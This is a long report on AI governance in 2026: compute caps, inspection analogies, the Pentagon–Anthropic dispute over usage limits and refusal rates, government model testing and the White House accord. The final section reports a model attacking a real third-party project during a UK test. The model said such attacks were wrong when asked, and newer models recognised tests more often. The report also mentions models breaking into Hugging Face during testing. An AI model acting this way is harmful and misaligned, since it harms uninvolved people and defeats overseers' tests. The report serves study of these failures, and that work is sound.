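Figures disclosed in December 2026 weakened the case for caps on training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. According to 机器之心, Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

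Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for US rules. An American regulator can enforce that threshold by demanding a company's records, but a foreign inspector relying on satellites could not enforce it.

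In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored chips might already be enough for dangerous work. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest, which may have used several times more computation, and that the answer depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right that the disclosure does not settle whether unmonitored chips are enough, but it does mean that a safe cap is lower than many drafters assumed and would gain less time.

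Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. An agreement could limit a company's total computing power instead of the size of each training run. Companies would find this limit harder to evade by splitting up their work, and inspectors could check it by counting chips. It would also restrict the computing used to serve customers, unless inspectors could distinguish that from the computing used for research.

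#### Measuring the model instead

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure means a better model. Unlike a count of computing operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of a limit on loss but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at little cost, since customers do not pay for low loss.

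In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would do some good, although companies could cheat. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter "Z" would have an infinitely bad perplexity score but remain very capable. Auditors would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods under the limit without using them. Those methods could then produce a sudden jump in capabilities if the limit ended or a rival stole them.

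Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much research AI does by itself. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to that of employees. This would describe a model's dangers far better than a count of chips. But the cap appealed to rivals because they could check it from outside, and no foreign government could observe any of this that way. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's experts work in its best laboratories.

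### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors materials that are easier to measure than AI. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a state might make one bomb.

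Under a standard agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check them by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras watch the material between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

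Accounts of nuclear material are never perfect. A large plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and design checks as well as weighing.

After discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors access to more places at short notice in states that accept it, but they still depend on those states to let them in. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation. In the following months, inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

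Inspectors can count chips as they can measure plutonium, but the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the file can run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Chip inspectors would therefore have to stop a violation before or during training, whereas nuclear inspectors can still look for the plutonium afterwards.

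### Chemical and biological weapons bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has studied AI but does not inspect it. One reason for its interest is an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company published in 2022. They changed a model for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and designing a molecule is easier than producing it.

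The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) launched a research challenge on AI in 2024 and held a conference on the subject in Morocco that October. A working group of its scientific advisers began studying the risks and uses of AI in 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone to make chemical weapons, which would cover knowingly supplying an AI model for that purpose, but OPCW inspectors have no right to examine the model.

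The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support office. Since 2023, a working group of its members, which decides by consensus, has discussed verification and a permanent system for reviewing new science, including AI. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. AI might help analysts search trade records, publications and satellite images for signs of a biological weapons programme, but this would not verify limits on AI itself.

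### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and test whether the projects met safety standards. The next month António Guterres said he favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The expert body he then appointed considered such an agency in its final report of September 2024 but did not recommend creating it at that stage.

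An AI agency could keep the chip registry, send inspectors to declared sites and develop sensors that no single government controlled. Offering access to computing or advanced models could persuade countries to join, although it would spread some of the abilities the agency was meant to contain.

The IAEA is a poor model for verifying limits on AI among the leading powers. The five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect only the civilian plants they choose, and it has never monitored their arsenals. The United States and Russia instead inspected each other's bases under treaties such as New START. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would leave American and Chinese laboratories largely uninspected.

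Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model in 2023, based on civil aviation. An international body would certify countries' regulators instead of inspecting companies, and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed certification. Foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets this way. But each government would have to believe that its rival's regulator was honest, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could verify each other's domestic enforcement. These two countries would probably learn more at first from a small exchange of inspectors at a few declared data centres than from a new agency, because the exchange would show whether either will admit the other's inspectors.

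## Military contracts with AI developers

The Pentagon is a customer of American AI laboratories. In 2026, a disagreement over how the military may use a model it has bought led to a federal ban on one of the country's leading developers and to two lawsuits.

### From contract to classified network

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

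A developer needs clearances and approvals as well as a contract to get its model onto a military network. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and its model Claude needed separate approvals for use on government cloud systems. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other firms' platforms.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Anthropic's model before approving it. Once a version is running, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. Nobody can patch the model like ordinary software, so changing its behaviour requires training a new one, which the Pentagon must also test and approve.

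According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models it provides to the military stay in the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around them. OpenAI can therefore still change what the system will do after the military has started using it.

Usage terms became a safety question because developers lose most of their other safeguards on a classified network. The public version of Claude has three safeguards: its training, software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. If Anthropic thinks the model is unreliable at some task, it can train the model to refuse that task before delivery or ask the customer to promise not to use it that way, but it cannot directly check whether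 the customer keeps the promise. Biddle notes that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei did not know.

### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The existing terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

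Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael described a more intrusive company in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the military would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. The court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

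In his January strategy, Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

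On the afternoon of 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal finding on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

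### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | District court in California, 27 August: unlawful | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
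| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin in California stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's ban in March and ruled on the whole case in August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, but by August its lawyers had retreated from the claim that the company had a back door. MeriTalk reported that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

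The D.C. Circuit, interpreting a broader law, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but ruled that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

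The courts disagreed less about the technology than the results suggest. Lin relied on the fact that a model does not change after it is delivered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment before the second ruling, and that the majority relied instead on the company's control over training and updates. A replacement model could behave differently, and the Pentagon's own tests are the main protection against that. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves less time for those tests.

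Katsas's reading could apply to any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. According to a second law firm's analysis, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the government could likewise use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding them was necessary for national security.

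On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). However, three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

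For now, contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, while civilian agencies may use it. In September the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he described is much wider than the two limits in the court record.

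Parts of the government never stopped working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", and an agency could trust a company's tool for finding flaws without wanting to depend on the company's terms in battle. But a supplier that might sabotage one model might also sabotage the other, so the distinction supports the Pentagon's complaint about terms more than its claim about sabotage.

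### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company says the contract protects three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It has published extracts but not the full text.

| Wording in the extracts | What it binds |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Sets the law as the general limit |
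| It will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Forbids only what some other rule already forbids |
| It "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Rules out deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data, but not accidental collection |

The weapons clause is weak because the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. OpenAI relies more on restricting the model to the cloud, arguing that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. This restriction keeps the model off the drone, but a drone with a data link could still receive targets from it.

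OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current rules even if they change. The weapons extract cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, but refers to other laws and policies without dates. This could soon matter because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

The surveillance clause is stronger. OpenAI and the Pentagon added it on 2 March after public criticism, but had not formally signed the new wording a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers personal data bought from commercial sources, one of the gaps in the law that worried Amodei. The Pentagon was willing to state a limit on surveillance in the same week that it blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but as The Intercept (2026) pointed out, outsiders cannot tell whether the contract includes that assurance.

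It is also unclear how OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack fits with the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi argues that both sides fought over the wording because they believed an "all legal use" clause would bar a vendor from building a system that refuses lawful requests. If that is right, OpenAI's filters could breach the contract unless another clause protects them.

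In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The announcement allows "lawful operational use", and the word "operational" does not obviously add a limit. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so soldiers no longer depend on any single developer's terms.

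### "Minimal refusal rates"

The contract records include a Pentagon request for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording is in the final contract. OpenAI says the wording appeared in a draft and that the company rejected it.

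The government's statements leave some doubt about whether the document was a signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was one. Hours later the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, then said that the correct version would follow. The later agreement has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out its text. The records therefore show which terms the Pentagon wanted in early 2026, but not whether it obtained them.

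Anthropic has promoted Claude Gov as a model that "refuses less", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. There is also an innocent reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

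A single refusal rate does not distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 10 are unlawful. The model refuses 9 of the unlawful requests and mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones, so about 100 of its 109 refusals are errors. The developer could lower the rate by fixing those errors, but removing all refusals would be easier. That would fully meet the Pentagon's target while letting all 10 unlawful requests through. A better contract would set separate targets for mistaken and correct refusals.

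### Who should set the limits

The government's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, officials who answer to voters and courts decide how to use force.
2. A vendor that sets limits beyond the law takes part of that decision away from them.
3. A vendor should therefore sell its model for every lawful use or not sell it to the military at all.

The first premise is strong, and some critics of military AI share it. Khlaaf, for example, also worries about companies making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility. The second is weaker, because a buyer who knows about a limit in advance can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Zvi adds that such restrictions are ordinary in defence contracts. A limit does restrict the buyer's options when only one developer can do the job, and that was closer to the truth when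 Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it justifies ending a contract but not forbidding other companies to do business with the vendor.

The developer's argument runs as follows:

1. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.
2. The developer knows best where its model is unreliable.
3. The developer should therefore be able to set limits beyond the law.

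The first premise is most convincing for surveillance. Officials can buy scattered records about millions of people, and AI makes it easy to combine them into a profile of each person. But legislators could restrict this by law, and a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation because they bind only that company's customers. The premise is less convincing for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 already covers them.

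The second premise holds for how a developer trained its model and how the model failed in the laboratory, but less clearly for how the model performs in military work, which Anthropic cannot observe. It also supports a temporary limit, lasting until tests show that the model is good enough, better than a permanent one. Anthropic's weapons limit was roughly of this kind, since Amodei objected that present models are not reliable enough. The surveillance limit also rests on a moral view about privacy, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection.

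### A refusal during an operation

Suppose a headquarters uses a model to match drones with enemy missile launchers, and officers approve each strike. During a heavy attack, there are too many launchers for the officers to review. The commander tells the model to approve the strikes itself, a use that Pentagon lawyers have cleared, and the model refuses.

The government argues that this is intolerable because the commander has the legal authority, can see the battle and will be held responsible for the result, while the developer will bear very little responsibility. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the commander could phone the company to ask for an exception, but that would be useless once missiles were in the air.

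The developer could reply that the refusal may be correct. Perhaps its tests showed that the model mistakes a lorry for a launcher one time in 20. Without the refusal, a commander under attack would have unknowingly accepted that error rate.

Neither the military nor the developer should want the commander to discover the model's limit in the middle of a battle. A commander who had known a month earlier could have brought more officers or a different system. This is a reason to prefer limits stated in the contract and shown in test results over refusals that users have not been told about. Anthropic's contract terms could do little by themselves, however, because they do not make the model refuse anything. If Claude's training had not covered the case, it would have approved the strikes.

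The harder disagreement comes before the operation, when testers find the refusal and someone must decide whether to remove it. If the developer wants to keep the refusal because of the system's error rate, the Pentagon can measure that rate, and the dispute is about evidence. No test will settle the dispute if the developer's reason is moral. In that case, the government has the better claim to decide what its forces do, though the company keeps the right not to supply them.

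The same headquarters might also give the model a plainly illegal order, such as striking a hospital that has no military use. Soldiers have a duty to refuse such an order, but a model that refuses almost nothing would carry it out. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore protects people only if someone checks each use against the law.

### How buying changes the management of risk

The Pentagon learns things about frontier models as a customer that it could not easily learn as a regulator. All four of the 2025 agreements provide for two-way information exchange, and the records also cover risk forecasting and tabletop exercises. OpenAI promises to provide cleared engineers and safety researchers, and its February contract allows staff to work alongside combat commands. These people can warn an officer that a model is bad at a task before the officer relies on it.

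The Pentagon also gains leverage over developers, more from its power to exclude them than from its spending. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mainly because so many other firms do business with the military. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation.

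The Pentagon could use its leverage over AI developers to demand better testing, but in 2026 it demanded fewer limits instead. In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that finds its model unreliable at choosing targets now has a commercial reason to disclose this quietly or leave it out of the contract.

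Developers have still voiced some objections despite this pressure. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and in July it published principles that repeat its three limits and support legislation on the riskiest military uses. The principles describe a company's role as "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier moved to OpenAI from a post as deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. People like Zier bring each side knowledge of the other, but the Brennan Center warns that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake.

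### Chinese contracts and downloaded models

The Chinese armed forces also buy from private firms, under a policy called military-civil fusion. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership.

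A Chinese company would find it much harder to fight its own country's military in public or in court, as Anthropic has done. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Communist Party controls both the courts and the army. The absence of public disputes is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers have no doubts about military uses of their models.

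China's army may not need an agreement with a developer, because several of the best Chinese models are free to download. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, the company released its next model, R1, under a standard licence without that restriction. Reuters found DeepSeek's models named in Chinese military tenders during 2025. An army that downloads a model can retrain it to refuse fewer requests, and the developer cannot switch it off. But the army does not get the developer's engineers to explain where the model fails.

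## Government testing of models and the handling of dangerous discoveries

An army that buys or downloads a model may discover the model's weaknesses only while using it. Government testers try to find those weaknesses before the developer releases the model. These testers include civilian institutes and, since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

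### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration drafted its AI executive order in response to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. It invited AI executives to watch the president sign it in May, then cancelled the ceremony. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

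The text of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and use it to set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
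3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it as early as 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still take part.

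The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help a terrorist grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also does not specify what officials should do if a test goes badly. Access shortly before release does little about dangers that arise earlier, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

Trump also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. Its staff are to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. Such triage matters when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. If models found 5,000 flaws and engineers fixed 50 a week, the repairs would take almost two years.

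Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out, stating that nothing in the testing process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump would have needed authority from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

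### How voluntary the process is

On 10 June, CISA issued a binding directive telling civilian agencies to stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores when they rank software flaws. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for those agencies since the order.

The government then showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A company that cannot quickly check its users' nationality may have to block all of them to comply.

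Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman told users this was "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the process is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same argument. Their case is strong because a company will hesitate to refuse a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's model off the market.

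In some ways, however, the developers have less protection than a licensing system would give them. A firm that wants to open a chemical plant can read the standards and usually go to court if officials refuse permission. An AI developer outside the programme cannot read the standards, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August. The main companies had not seen it when the White House invited them to a briefing a few days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

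*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

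The reviews may be stricter than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's work to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped dangerous models or delayed useful ones.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

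On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and Trump described its approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control.

| Layer | Who does the checking | Who chooses them |
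|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models during training and use | Engineers and safety staff | The company |
| A team that checks whether the monitoring works | Other staff | The company |
| Independent assessment | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company |
| Oversight of the other three | Independent directors | The company's board |

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor or set a common testing method. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

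The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

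On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They are to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others before reporting around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

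### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, which belongs to the science ministry, tests models by agreement with developers. It can get security advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A developer can therefore show the institute an unreleased model without giving it directly to an intelligence agency, and the institute can publish much of its research. But because testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse access or grant it too late for the tests to affect the release.

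The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works in much the same way. NIST, its parent agency, announced the center's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Trump administration's June order, however, moved the most important judgment from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and NIST is only one of the bodies that officials consult.

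VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That is plausible for hacking and codebreaking, but it would not make the NSA the best judge of whether a model can help grow a virus or is likely to deceive its developer.

Testing for nuclear weapons risks requires yet another agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal as part of the Energy Department. It knows which facts would help a bomb-maker, but it cannot give a company a list of classified facts to block. Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024. The agency's experts supplied indicators, safe to share, of dangerous conversations, and Anthropic used artificial conversations to build a filter. In August 2025 the company reported that the filter had distinguished dangerous from harmless conversations with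 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

Conner asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. Altman, however, told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in both countries will become more important as models improve.

### When a British test attacked a real project

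In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. During the test, the model attacked a real software project run by someone uninvolved in the test. In its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who had only questioned it about right and wrong might have thought it safe.

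Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. The replays cannot fully establish whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they recognise a test.

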